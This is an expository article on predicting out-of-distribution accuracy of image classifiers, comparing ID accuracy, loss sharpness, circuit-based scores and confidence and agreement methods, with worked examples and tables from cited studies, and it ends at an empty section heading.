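# Sharpness and in-distribution accuracy as predictors of out-of-distribution generalisation

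## The predictors and the data they need

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to an animal species, or a tissue image to "tumour" or "no tumour". Its developers train it on labelled examples and then test it on others kept out of training. That test is a good guide to later performance as long as the later inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Often they do not, because scanners, patients and writing styles differ from place to place, and accuracy then tends to fall. A model's out-of-distribution generalisation is how well it performs on such inputs.

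Researchers often predict how well a model will generalise out of distribution from its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, or from the sharpness of the loss surface around its weights. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and sharpness is how much it rises when the weights are changed slightly. Anyone who has the model and its training data can compute both numbers without data from the new setting, so each number stays the same for a given model whatever the new setting is. Most of the evidence about these predictors comes from image classifiers, and a smaller part comes from small language classifiers, so applying it to large generative models would be an extrapolation.

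### A tissue classifier in a new hospital

Two moments call for a prediction, as Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, point out: before deployment someone has to choose a model, and after deployment someone has to notice when it stops working. One of their test cases is Camelyon17, a collection of digitised tissue slides from five hospitals on which a classifier has to detect tumours. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on slides from some of the hospitals and tested them both there and at two hospitals the networks had never seen. The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives average accuracies for groups of networks that differ in what they had learned before they saw any tissue:

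| Starting point of the networks | Training hospitals | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 93.4% | 68.6% |
| Earlier training on filling in hidden parts of images | 91.2% | 83.6% |
| Earlier training on ImageNet-21k, a large set of labelled photographs | 97.9% | 91.7% |

A new hospital that expected the 93.4% to hold there would be wrong by about 25 percentage points. It would also not have chosen the second group, which scores slightly lower at the training hospitals but much higher at the new ones.

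Slides from the training hospitals, including held-out slides, are source data, or in-distribution (ID) data. Slides from the new hospitals are shifted data, also called target data or out-of-distribution (OOD) data. ID accuracy is the share of correct predictions on held-out labelled source data. OOD accuracy, the quantity to predict, is the same share on shifted data. When source data come from several places, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, compute the accuracy for each place and give every place equal weight, so that a large hospital does not count for more than a small one.

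### Three levels of access

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups evaluation methods by how much data from the new setting is available, which limits what a forecaster can do. With labelled shifted data, no forecast is needed, because pathologists at the new hospital can label a sample of slides and someone can count the model's correct answers. With unlabelled shifted data, the hospital has scanned its slides but nobody has diagnosed them, and a method can examine how the model behaves on them, for example how confident it is. With source data only, there are no slides from the new hospital, so any forecast has to come from the model and the data it learned from.

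The source-only situation can arise in practice. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) mention clinical diagnostics as a field where even unlabelled samples from the target distribution may be scarce, or may arrive only after the developers have committed to a model. ID accuracy and sharpness can both be used in this situation, as can many other measures. In *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested more than 40 that need only the trained model and its training data.

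Some rules pick among saved versions of a model using source data alone. Liu and colleagues prove that no such rule can always pick the version with the best OOD accuracy if any shift is possible. If versions A and B disagree on some input, one possible new setting consists of that input alone with the label A predicts, and another consists of the same input with the label B predicts. The source data are identical in both cases, so the rule makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one. A source-only score can still be useful if the shifts that occur in practice have some regularity, but only experiments can show whether they do.

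ID accuracy and sharpness both need labels, though. ID accuracy counts correct answers on held-out source data, and sharpness is computed from the loss, which compares the model's outputs with the right answers. Neither measure needs shifted data. The term "label-free" normally means that the shifted data has no labels. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks methods for this setting. The simplest is the model's average confidence on the shifted inputs, which needs no labels at all. Another takes ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to shifted inputs, so it also needs source labels.

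Papers use the term "label-free" loosely. *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) describes its score as label-free, although the score groups source examples by their labels and uses no shifted inputs. It is clearer to reserve "label-free" for methods that predict OOD accuracy from shifted inputs without their labels, and to call scores that use no shifted data, such as ID accuracy and sharpness, "source-only".

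### Measuring sharpness

Write the model's weights as one long vector w, and let L(w) be the average loss on the training examples. Now add a small perturbation δ to the weights. Worst-case sharpness with radius ρ is the largest rise in loss that a perturbation of length at most ρ can cause:

S_max = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of [L(w + δ) − L(w)]

Average-case sharpness is the mean rise when δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in every weight:

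S_avg = mean over δ ~ N(0, ρ²I) of [L(w + δ) − L(w)]

A point with low sharpness is flat. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) generalise both definitions to cover adaptive sharpness, where the perturbation of each weight scales with the weight's size. The average is easy to estimate by sampling noise. To estimate the maximum, they use gradient ascent on the loss and find that about 20 steps are usually enough.

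For a small radius both quantities reduce to simple expressions in the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives of the loss, with one entry for each pair of weights. The Hessian H describes how the surface curves around w. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, belongs to the direction in which the surface curves up most steeply, and the trace, the sum of the table's diagonal entries, equals the sum of all the eigenvalues. At a minimum of the loss,

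S_max ≈ (ρ²/2) · λ_max(H) and S_avg ≈ (ρ²/2) · tr(H).

Away from a minimum, the slope of the surface dominates worst-case sharpness, and S_max is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. The slope cancels out in average sharpness because random noise is as likely to point downhill as uphill.

For example, the two-weight loss L = (a·w₁² + b·w₂²)/2 is a bowl with its minimum at zero, where the Hessian has eigenvalues a and b. If ρ = 0.1, then ρ²/2 = 0.005. For a narrow bowl with a = 100 and b = 1, worst-case sharpness is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 and average-case sharpness is 0.005 × 101 = 0.505. For a wide bowl with a = b = 1, the two values are 0.005 and 0.01. By both measures, the narrow bowl is much sharper.

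The average exceeds the worst case here because the Gaussian noise does not stay within the radius. With a standard deviation of ρ in each weight, the typical length of δ grows with the square root of the number of weights, so in a network with a million weights it is about 1,000 times ρ. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) uses a different average, which keeps the length of the perturbation at exactly ρ and randomises only its direction. With that definition, the narrow bowl scores about 0.253 and the wide bowl 0.005, and the average can never exceed the worst case. Raw sharpness values from two papers are therefore not comparable unless the papers use the same definition as well as the same ρ.

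Worst-case and average-case sharpness can rank two minima in opposite orders. A third bowl, with a = b = 60, has a worst-case sharpness of 0.3, below the narrow bowl's 0.5, but an average-case sharpness of 0.6, above the narrow bowl's 0.505. More generally, Wen and colleagues prove that as the radius shrinks, minimising worst-case sharpness favours the minimum with the smallest top eigenvalue, whereas minimising average-case sharpness favours the one with the smallest trace. "Sharpness predicts OOD accuracy" is therefore a different claim under each definition.

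### Why flatness might help

The case for sharpness as a predictor is that a flat minimum should keep a low loss when the loss surface shifts slightly. Every dataset has its own loss surface over the same weights, so moving a model to a new hospital changes the surface. Suppose the new surface is the old one shifted sideways by 0.1. The weights stay where they were, so they are now 0.1 away from the minimum. In the wide bowl, the loss rises by 0.005 whichever way the surface shifted, while in the narrow bowl it rises by 0.5 if the shift was along w₁ and by only 0.005 if it was along w₂. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace this intuition back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1995.

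This hypothesis needs testing, and it relies on a fairly strong assumption that a shift moves the loss surface a little without changing its shape. A different scanner might instead change which image features are associated with a tumour. The loss at the trained weights could then rise by an amount that has little to do with the curvature there. In a 2024 survey of the field, Yu and colleagues judged that the relation between flatness and OOD generalisation was still unclear.

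Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. The strong form is that sharpness correlates closely with generalisation across models. The weak form is that the flattest models generalise well, though some sharp ones may too. A poor overall correlation would refute the strong form but not the weak one.

### Comparing two orderings

Researchers usually test a source-only score by ranking many models by that score and comparing the result with the models' ranking by OOD accuracy on one shifted dataset. Rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Ranking many shifted datasets for one fixed model is a separate task.

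The three groups of tissue classifiers can stand in for three models. By ID accuracy the order is ImageNet-21k, random weights, hidden-parts training. By OOD accuracy it is ImageNet-21k, hidden-parts training, random weights. Kendall's tau goes through the pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

The two orderings agree on both pairs that involve ImageNet-21k and disagree on the remaining pair, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. Spearman's coefficient compares ranks instead. With n models, no ties, and d the difference between a model's two ranks,

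r = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank differences here are 0, 1 and 1, which gives r = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The same two orderings score 0.33 on one scale and 0.5 on the other, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which coefficient each one uses.

With three models, τ can take only four values, so serious tests need many more models. Banerjee and colleagues rank 48, and Andriushchenko and colleagues use 56 in one experiment. The sign of τ depends on whether sharpness is compared with error or accuracy. If flatter models do better, sharpness correlates positively with test error and negatively with accuracy. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between models. The swapped pair above differs by 15 points at the new hospitals, but it lowers τ no more than a swap between two models a tenth of a point apart.

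### Test error and the generalisation gap

Studies of sharpness differ in what they try to predict. Andriushchenko and colleagues correlate sharpness with test error, the share of wrong predictions. Nakai and colleagues correlate it with the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, with test accuracy measured on shifted data in the shifted version. If every model fits its training data perfectly, the gap equals the test error. Otherwise, the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. For example, a model with 99% training accuracy and 70% accuracy on shifted data has a gap of 29 points and a test error of 30%, while one with 60% and 55% has a gap of only 5 points but a test error of 45%.

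Something similar happens in real data. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations, *Inside-Out* reports that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k averaged 80.7% accuracy at the familiar location and 34.4% elsewhere, a drop of 46 points. Networks trained from random weights fell from 56.5% to 22.1%, a drop of 34 points. These drops start from held-out accuracy instead of training accuracy, but the arithmetic works the same way. Yu and colleagues warn that developers can shrink such a drop artificially, for instance with heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights that can lower ID accuracy.

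One objection to raw OOD accuracy is that a larger network may score higher on shifted data merely because it is better at everything, without being any more robust. The gap is a reasonable target for measuring how much a shift lowers a model's accuracy. But a hospital choosing a classifier needs to know the accuracy itself, and a strong correlation between sharpness and the gap is little help in choosing unless the candidates have similar training accuracy.

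## Why the two baselines drop out when one model meets many shifted datasets

A hospital choosing a classifier compares many models on the same new slides. After installing one, it compares that model's performance across many batches of slides, from new scanners, other clinics or later years. ID accuracy and sharpness can serve as baselines in the first comparison but not in the second, because each has only one value per model, which is the same for every batch. *Inside-Out* includes both kinds of comparison.

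### Many models on one shift, then one model on many

For the comparison before deployment, the team built pools of vision transformers from six starting points: random weights, MAE (training with parts of the image hidden), ImageNet-21k, ImageNet-1k and two versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. From each starting point they trained networks with different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays, sometimes adjusting the whole network and sometimes only its final layer. For two of the three datasets, the published settings give 24 networks per starting point, or 144 in total for each training domain.

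One of those two datasets is PACS, which has pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, cartoons, art paintings and sketches. The other is Terra Incognita, which has four camera locations. In both, the team trained on one domain at a time and tested on each of the other three, giving 12 tasks per dataset. Camelyon17 adds two more tasks, one for each new hospital.

For the comparison after deployment, they followed one network per dataset across many shifted domains:

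- On PACS, the source data are sketches. The team split each of the other three styles at random into three parts, which gives 9 shifted domains.
- On Camelyon17, they trained on 16 of 50 slides, all from two of the five hospitals. Each of the other 34 slides, which come from different patients, counts as a domain.
- On FMoW, a set of satellite images, the domains are five regions in each of two time periods, so 10 in total.
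- On ImageNet there are 27 domains. Two are a set of sketches and a newer test set called ImageNet-v2. The other 25 come from five kinds of artificial blur, snow and frost, each at five levels of severity.

The team computes its own scores from the network's internals, which it treats as a graph of components. It estimates how much the output changes when the signal on one connection is replaced with its average over the dataset, and calls the resulting list of connections and their weights a circuit. To rank models, the team uses Dependency Depth Bias (DDB), the logarithm of the ratio between the weight on deep layers and the weight on shallow ones. A high value means that the network relies mostly on its later layers. The variant DDBout counts only connections that lead directly to the output. To rank shifts, the team uses the Circuit Shift Score (CSS), the distance between the circuit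 on source images and the circuit on shifted images. Unlike ID accuracy and sharpness, CSS can take a different value for each shifted domain.

### A constant puts nothing in order

Take one model f, its source data S, and m shifted datasets on which the model has accuracies a₁, …, a_m. A source-only score is some function s(f, S). The shifted datasets do not appear in it, so it has the same value c for all of them. Pearson's correlation between the scores and the accuracies is

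r = Σ(s_j − s̄)(a_j − ā) / √( Σ(s_j − s̄)² · Σ(a_j − ā)² ).

Every s_j equals the mean s̄, so the numerator and denominator of Pearson's r are both zero and r is undefined. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks, and it is also undefined because all m datasets tie on the score and share the average rank (m + 1)/2. If tied pairs count as zero, Kendall's tau equals 0 because every pair is tied. A common variant, tau-b, leaves tied pairs out of the denominator, so it is also 0/0.

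Neither baseline can be used in the second comparison, because each gives a model only one value, while the model has 9, 34, 10 or 27 different accuracies to predict. This explanation is an inference from the design of the experiment. It applies to any other score computed only from source data, and it is not evidence that ID accuracy or sharpness is a poor predictor.

Software can still print a number for a constant score. The rank-difference formula for Spearman's coefficient is valid only without ties. With a constant score, Σd² is always n(n² − 1)/12, so the formula returns exactly 0.5 regardless of the number of datasets or their accuracies. Estimating sharpness also often involves random noise, so re-estimating it for each dataset gives slightly different values that can be ranked. With nine datasets, a random ranking gives a Spearman coefficient above 0.6 or below −0.6 about one time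 in ten.

Computing sharpness from the loss on each shifted dataset would make it vary between datasets, but this requires labels for the shifted data, and with those labels one can measure accuracy directly instead of predicting it.

Whether a score is constant depends on the data used to compute it, not the type of score. The circuit score of Banerjee and colleagues can be constant or vary. For a single domain, it compares the model's circuits on source data with its circuits on that domain, so it varies by domain. To rank models, they average this score over a sample of domains, which gives one number per model. Like ID accuracy, that average cannot rank shifts for a fixed model.

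According to its abstract in the conference proceedings, *Inside-Out* improves on existing scores by an average of 13.4% before deployment and 34.1% after it. The abstract on its conference page gives 11.0% and 45.3%. Both report a larger gain after deployment, but ID accuracy, which has the highest average rank correlation of the existing scores before deployment, cannot be used as a baseline after it. The larger gain is therefore weak evidence that circuits are more useful for monitoring than for choosing a model.

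A high rank correlation is also easier to reach on the nine PACS domains than on nine independent ones. The domains are random thirds of three styles, and thirds of the same style should have nearly the same accuracy. Suppose a score puts the three styles in the right order and keeps the thirds of each style together. Even if it reverses the order within every style, Σd² is only 24 and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 144/720 = 0.8. If the order within each style is random, the coefficient averages 0.9. An uninformative score would put the three styles in the right order one time in six. The 34 slides of Camelyon17 are a harder test, although slides from the same hospital are not fully independent either.

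### The same constant as an estimate of accuracy

Suppose a model has an ID accuracy of 0.92, and its true accuracies on four shifted datasets are 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. ID accuracy is the same number for all four datasets, so it can't show which is hardest. It can still be used as an estimate for each one, by assuming that the shift doesn't affect accuracy. The errors are then 0.07, 0.22, 0.37 and 0.52, so the mean absolute error is 1.18/4 = 0.295.

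A second method might estimate 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for the same datasets. It orders them perfectly, so Spearman's coefficient is 1, but its errors are 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.375. That is larger than the error of the constant, which has no rank correlation. ID accuracy therefore remains a usable baseline whenever a study scores error in accuracy points.

The "no change" baseline is also easy to interpret. If accuracy falls on every shifted dataset, the baseline's mean absolute error is the average fall, so a method with a larger error does worse than assuming that the shift did no harm. How hard the baseline is to beat depends on the data. In the averages that *Inside-Out* reports for its six starting points, accuracy falls by 4 to 6 points on FMoW and by 34 to 49 points on Terra Incognita. An estimator with an average error of 10 points would do worse than the baseline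 on FMoW but much better on Terra Incognita.

Sharpness has no such second use, because a sharpness value such as 0.3 is not an estimate of accuracy. To derive an estimate from it, a forecaster would need other models whose sharpness and OOD accuracy are both known, and would have to assume that the same relation holds for the new model. Banerjee and colleagues likewise apply mean absolute error only to calibrated predictors, meaning those whose output is itself an estimate of accuracy, and compare all other predictors by rank.

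To decide whether to keep a model running, a user needs an accuracy estimate in points. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates a model's performance from its confidence on unlabelled data, mainly for medical images taken under varying conditions. One proposed use is to check whether the estimate meets the acceptance criteria of the place where the model will run. Knowing only that clinic B is harder than clinic A is not enough for this check. In the example above, with a required accuracy of 0.80, a user relying on the "no change" estimate would approve all four datasets, although only the first qualifies. The "no change" estimate is a fair baseline for average error, but it cannot be used to detect a drop in accuracy.

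CSS, by contrast, can rank shifts, but its values are distances rather than accuracies. *Inside-Out* sets an alarm threshold by measuring how the score relates to accuracy on images altered with artificial effects such as fog, noise and cartoon-like filters. The threshold therefore depends on real shifts behaving like the artificial ones.

### Both baselines return when models are ranked

With many models and one shifted dataset, ID accuracy and sharpness vary from model to model, and every coefficient is defined again. The supplement to *Inside-Out* prints Spearman's coefficient on each scatter plot. Averaged by dataset, the coefficients are:

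| Dataset | Tasks | ID accuracy | Sharpness | DDBout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 12 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Terra Incognita | 12 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The supplement's text mentions 34 tasks, but its plots cover 26. Over those 26, the averages are 0.79 for ID accuracy, 0.31 for sharpness and 0.86 for DDBout. ID accuracy even beats average confidence on the shifted images (0.67).

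On PACS, the circuit score barely improves on ID accuracy, and in two of the 12 tasks it is slightly behind. Its advantage is clearer on the other two datasets. Unlike ID accuracy, DDB also needs a threshold τ to determine which layers count as deep. The supplement reports results at five thresholds for a related score, DDBdeep. Its Spearman coefficient is 0.853 at the best threshold and between 0.630 and 0.788 at the other four, which is roughly level with ID accuracy or below it. The team identified the best threshold by the score's correlation with OOD performance, which a user without labels for the shifted data could not do. Some of DDB's advantage may therefore come from tuning, though it is a point in its favour that one threshold does well across datasets.

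Sharpness has almost no relation to OOD performance on PACS, where its coefficients run from −0.13 to 0.28. On Terra Incognita, all 12 coefficients are positive, from 0.47 to 0.78. The plots do not show whether a high value means a sharp network or a flat one. If it means sharp, sharper networks did better at new camera locations, contrary to the flatness hypothesis. If the team reversed the sign so that high means flat, the Terra Incognita result supports the hypothesis. Either way, sharpness was fairly informative on Terra Incognita and uninformative on PACS, even though the six starting points were the same.

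Source-only scores can rank models, but they give the same ranking for every shift, which is a milder form of the constancy problem. On Camelyon17, both tasks use the same networks with the same ID accuracies, yet ID accuracy has a coefficient of 0.84 at one new hospital and 0.51 at the other. For sharpness, the coefficients are −0.12 and 0.28. The coefficients change only because the true order of the networks differs between the hospitals.

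A source-only ranking orders the models the same way at every hospital, which limits how accurate it can be on average. If two models swap places between two hospitals, the ranking gets the pair right at one and wrong at the other, so the pair contributes zero to the average Kendall's tau. If the true orders at the two hospitals have a tau of τ₁₂ with each other and there are no ties, a share (1 − τ₁₂)/2 of all pairs swap, and the ranking's average tau over both hospitals is at most (1 + τ₁₂)/2. With τ₁₂ = 0.4, for instance, 30% of pairs swap and the average tau is at most 0.7.

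DDBout does not have this ceiling because it depends on the shifted images. For networks trained at location 43 of Terra Incognita, its values are roughly 1.5 to 2.5 when the target is location 38 and 2.5 to 4 when it is location 46. The networks are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the images.

### How much of the 0.88 comes from the choice of models

A pool that runs from random weights to ImageNet-21k contains some very easy comparisons. On PACS, the averages for the six starting points in *Inside-Out* fall into two groups:

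| Starting point | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 47.7% | 20.1% |
| MAE | 58.0% | 24.2% |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 92.1% | 69.5% |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 91.3% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | 96.6% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet-1k | 92.2% | 65.8% |

The first two groups of networks are not much better on new styles than guessing among seven classes, which would give about 14%. Nobody choosing a model would consider them alongside the other four. Among those four, both ImageNet groups have higher ID accuracy than both CLIP groups, but lower OOD accuracy. Spearman's coefficient over the four averages is −0.6, so the strong groups' averages clearly do not produce the 0.88. But four averages whose OOD accuracies differ by less than four percentage points are not enough to show that ID accuracy misleads among strong models.

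As a rough calculation, suppose a third of the networks are weak and two thirds are strong, and a score separates the two groups perfectly but ranks networks randomly within each. In a large pool, Spearman's coefficient is then about 1 − (1/3)³ − (2/3)³ = 0.67. Separating barely working networks from working ones could therefore account for most of the 0.88. It is not the whole explanation, because to reach 0.88 the score would also need a coefficient of about 0.64 within the groups.

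The remaining agreement between ID and OOD accuracy probably comes from differences in training settings among models that share a starting point. For example, too high a learning rate can damage a pretrained network and lower both accuracies. ID accuracy would then be useful for identifying failed training runs, but less useful for choosing between two well-trained networks with different starting points.

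The same calculation makes the sharpness result on PACS look worse. A score that separated the two groups but ranked every pair within each group in the wrong order would reach about 0.33, and sharpness stays below that in all 12 tasks. Unless the groups overlap a good deal, sharpness did not reliably separate networks that average 20% to 24% on new styles from those that average 66% to 70%.

However, averages by starting point don't reliably reflect patterns among individual networks. On Camelyon17, the six averages fall in nearly the same order by in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, with only random weights and MAE swapped, and their Spearman coefficient is 0.94. Among the individual networks, the coefficient averages only 0.67. A proper answer for PACS would require computing the coefficient from the individual networks within each starting point.

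*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses a narrower pool of 1,000 vision transformers from a single family of designs, which differ in depth, width and similar attributes. It finds only a modest correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Within this family, the embedding dimension (the width of the internal representation) matters most for OOD accuracy, and depth matters only slightly. Results from a narrow pool may not extend beyond it, however. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) raises this problem for a related group of scores, which rate a network's internal representations without labels. Earlier tests typically checked one score on a few architectures and training methods, and the study found that the reliability of these scores depends on both. Because a rank correlation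 depends on both the score and the pool of models, a user should look for one measured on a pool that resembles the actual candidates.

### Reasons for leaving a baseline out

One common reason a results table omits ID accuracy or sharpness is that the baseline is constant by construction, as in the monitoring half of *Inside-Out*. In that case, a rank correlation is meaningless and the omission is correct.

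Another possible reason for dropping ID accuracy is that it uses no shifted data, whereas DDBout and the confidence methods use the shifted images, which makes the comparison uneven. A ranking of models should still include ID accuracy, because the comparison shows how much the extra information helps. Using the shifted images and extracting circuits raises the average coefficient from 0.88 to 0.90 on PACS and from 0.67 to 0.83 on Camelyon17. Extracting a circuit took about 1,585 milliseconds per batch of 32 images, compared with 123 for running the network. A hospital might well accept the extra computing time for the Camelyon17 gain but not for the PACS one, and it could not make that decision without the ID accuracy column.

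The third reason is access. Computing sharpness requires the weights and labelled training data, and a hospital that rents a classifier through an online service may have neither. ID accuracy is easier for the user to get, since the vendor can measure it once and publish it. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026), which studies how to estimate a new model's performance on new unlabelled data, lists limited access as a separate difficulty, because the evaluator has to work without modifying the model or its parameters. Taken strictly, that rules out sharpness, which requires changing the weights slightly, and also methods that replace signals inside the network. Limited access restricts who can use a score in practice, but a researcher who has the weights can still meaningfully test whether it works.

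*ODP Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting OOD performance, reports rank correlations for methods such as ATC, which counts the shifted inputs on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Whether such a benchmark should include ID accuracy depends on what it ranks. ID accuracy can't rank shifts for a fixed model, because it is the same for every shift. But a benchmark that ranks models should include it, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the methods improve on the simplest option.

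### When models and shifts both vary

Some studies pool every combination of model and shifted dataset, which mixes the two comparisons. This is a natural design for the problem in *Learning to Evaluate*, where both the model and the data are new. Because the pool contains several models, source-only scores vary and their correlations are defined. But a single pooled correlation can be very misleading.

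Take the model from the earlier example, now called A, and add a weaker model B:

| | ID accuracy | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 | Shift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

On every shift, ID accuracy correctly ranks A above B. The pool has eight model-shift combinations, which form 28 pairs. In 12 pairs, both combinations use the same model, so their ID accuracies tie. ID accuracy orders 10 of the other 16 pairs correctly and 6 incorrectly. For example, it ranks A on shift 4 above B on shift 1, although A does worse there. Kendall's tau, with ties counted as zero, is (10 − 6)/28 ≈ 0.14.

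A score that measures only how severe a shift is would give both models the same value. It would tie on the four pairs that compare A and B on the same shift and order the other 24 correctly, so its tau would be 24/28 ≈ 0.86. Because of those ties, it can't help someone choose between A and B, whereas ID accuracy makes the right choice every time. A reader of the pooled table would still conclude that the severity score is far better.

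The numbers come out this way because accuracy in this example varies much more across shifts than between models. The difference between the two models accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the eight accuracies, and differences between shifts account for the rest. No source-only score can therefore explain more than 8%. If the models were very different and the shifts mild, ID accuracy would look excellent in the pooled results but would still be no better at ranking shifts. It is therefore more informative to report the correlation across models for each shift and the correlation across shifts for each model, leaving the second blank for source-only scores.

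In the pooled setting, ID accuracy also combines well with methods that use shifted data. For example, one estimate in the benchmark by Deng and colleagues subtracts the drop in confidence from ID accuracy. For a single model, ID accuracy is the same on every shift, so it only sets the estimate's starting level, and the drop in confidence alone determines the order of the shifts. Across models, ID accuracy affects the order as well.

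## Methods that read unlabelled shifted data

A score computed from unlabelled shifted inputs can vary between shifted datasets, so it can rank shifts for a single model, which ID accuracy and sharpness cannot do. Several standard methods start from ID accuracy and use the shifted inputs to correct it.

### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

A classifier assigns a probability to every class, and its confidence in a prediction is the largest of these probabilities. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence on a dataset matches its accuracy. Average confidence on the shifted inputs can therefore be used to estimate accuracy without labels, but the estimate is too high when the model is overconfident, which is common under a shift.

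Difference of confidences (DoC) takes ID accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence. Suppose a model has an ID accuracy of 0.92, an average confidence of 0.95 on source data and an average confidence of 0.82 on one shifted dataset:

estimate = 0.92 − (0.95 − 0.82) = 0.79.

Subtracting the model's overconfidence on source data, 0.03, from its confidence on the shifted data, 0.82, gives the same estimate, 0.79. DoC is therefore exact if the model is equally overconfident on both datasets. If its true accuracy on the shifted data were 0.70, its overconfidence would have grown from 3 points to 12, and the estimate would be 9 points too high. For a fixed model, DoC ranks shifts in the same order as average confidence.

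Average thresholded confidence (ATC) also uses in-distribution (ID) accuracy, but it counts the inputs above a confidence threshold instead of averaging confidence. If the model classifies 920 of 1,000 held-out source images correctly, ATC sets the threshold so that exactly 80 of them fall below it. Its estimate on the source images therefore equals the ID accuracy. If the threshold is 0.70 and 230 of 1,000 shifted images fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 0.77. Changes in confidence that do not cross the threshold do not affect the estimate. For example, if confidence on many easy images falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the difference of confidences (DoC) estimate drops but the ATC estimate stays the same.

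*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 18 shifted test sets of digits, photographs and satellite images. The mean absolute error was 12.3 points for average confidence, 12.7 for DoC and about 8.5 for ATC. Correcting for the overconfidence visible on source data did not reduce the error on average, which suggests that most of the harmful overconfidence appeared only after the shift. Errors were often larger on natural shifts than on artificial ones. On Living-17, a dataset built from ImageNet, ATC's error was 5.4 points on corrupted images and 11.1 on the natural variant.

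### Agreement between models

On many shifts, the ID and OOD accuracies of different models lie close to a straight line when both are on a suitable scale. The line can be used to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, but fitting it directly requires labelled shifted data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fit the line without those labels by measuring agreement between pairs of networks, which is the share of inputs on which both make the same prediction. When the accuracies lie on a line, agreement on source data and agreement on shifted data also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

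The scale is the probit, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The procedure computes the agreement of every pair on both datasets, fits a slope a and an intercept b to the transformed values, and inserts each model's ID accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the agreement line has slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. A model with an ID accuracy of 92% has a probit of 1.405. The line maps this to a probit of 0.999, which is a predicted OOD accuracy of 84.1%. The line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 83.3%.

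This simple version, ALine-S, applies the same increasing function to every model whenever the slope is positive, so it ranks models exactly as ID accuracy does. The shifted data only determine how far accuracy falls. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreements. For two models h and h′, it writes

½[Φ⁻¹(OOD acc. of h) + Φ⁻¹(OOD acc. of h′)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(ID acc. of h) + Φ⁻¹(ID acc. of h′)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)}.

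In ALine-D, each pair of models gives one equation relating their OOD accuracies, and least squares over all the pairs estimates those accuracies. This requires at least three models. Because agreement differs from model to model, ALine-D can rank models with similar ID accuracy in a different order out of distribution.

The tests used at least 150 networks for most shifts. These are the mean absolute errors in points for four of them, with a version of DoC that needs only one shifted dataset:

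| Shifted data | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 4.51 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.89 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 13.30 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 4.46 |

On the first two datasets, R² (the share of variance the line explains) is above 0.99 for both accuracy and agreement. On Camelyon17, it is only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. Baek and colleagues point out that failure is therefore partly predictable, because a user can compute the fit of the agreement line without labels and distrust the estimates if it is poor. The confidence methods lack this useful check. Baek and colleagues also claim that ALine-D beats its competitors even where the line fails, but on iWildCam average confidence was slightly better.

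The method needs several models, which a hospital with one classifier may not have. Saved versions from a single training run can be used instead. With versions saved every five epochs (passes through the training data), ALine-D had an error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1. The match between the agreement and accuracy lines seems to be specific to neural networks. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, agreement often followed a different line from accuracy.

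### Gradients and curvature on the shifted data

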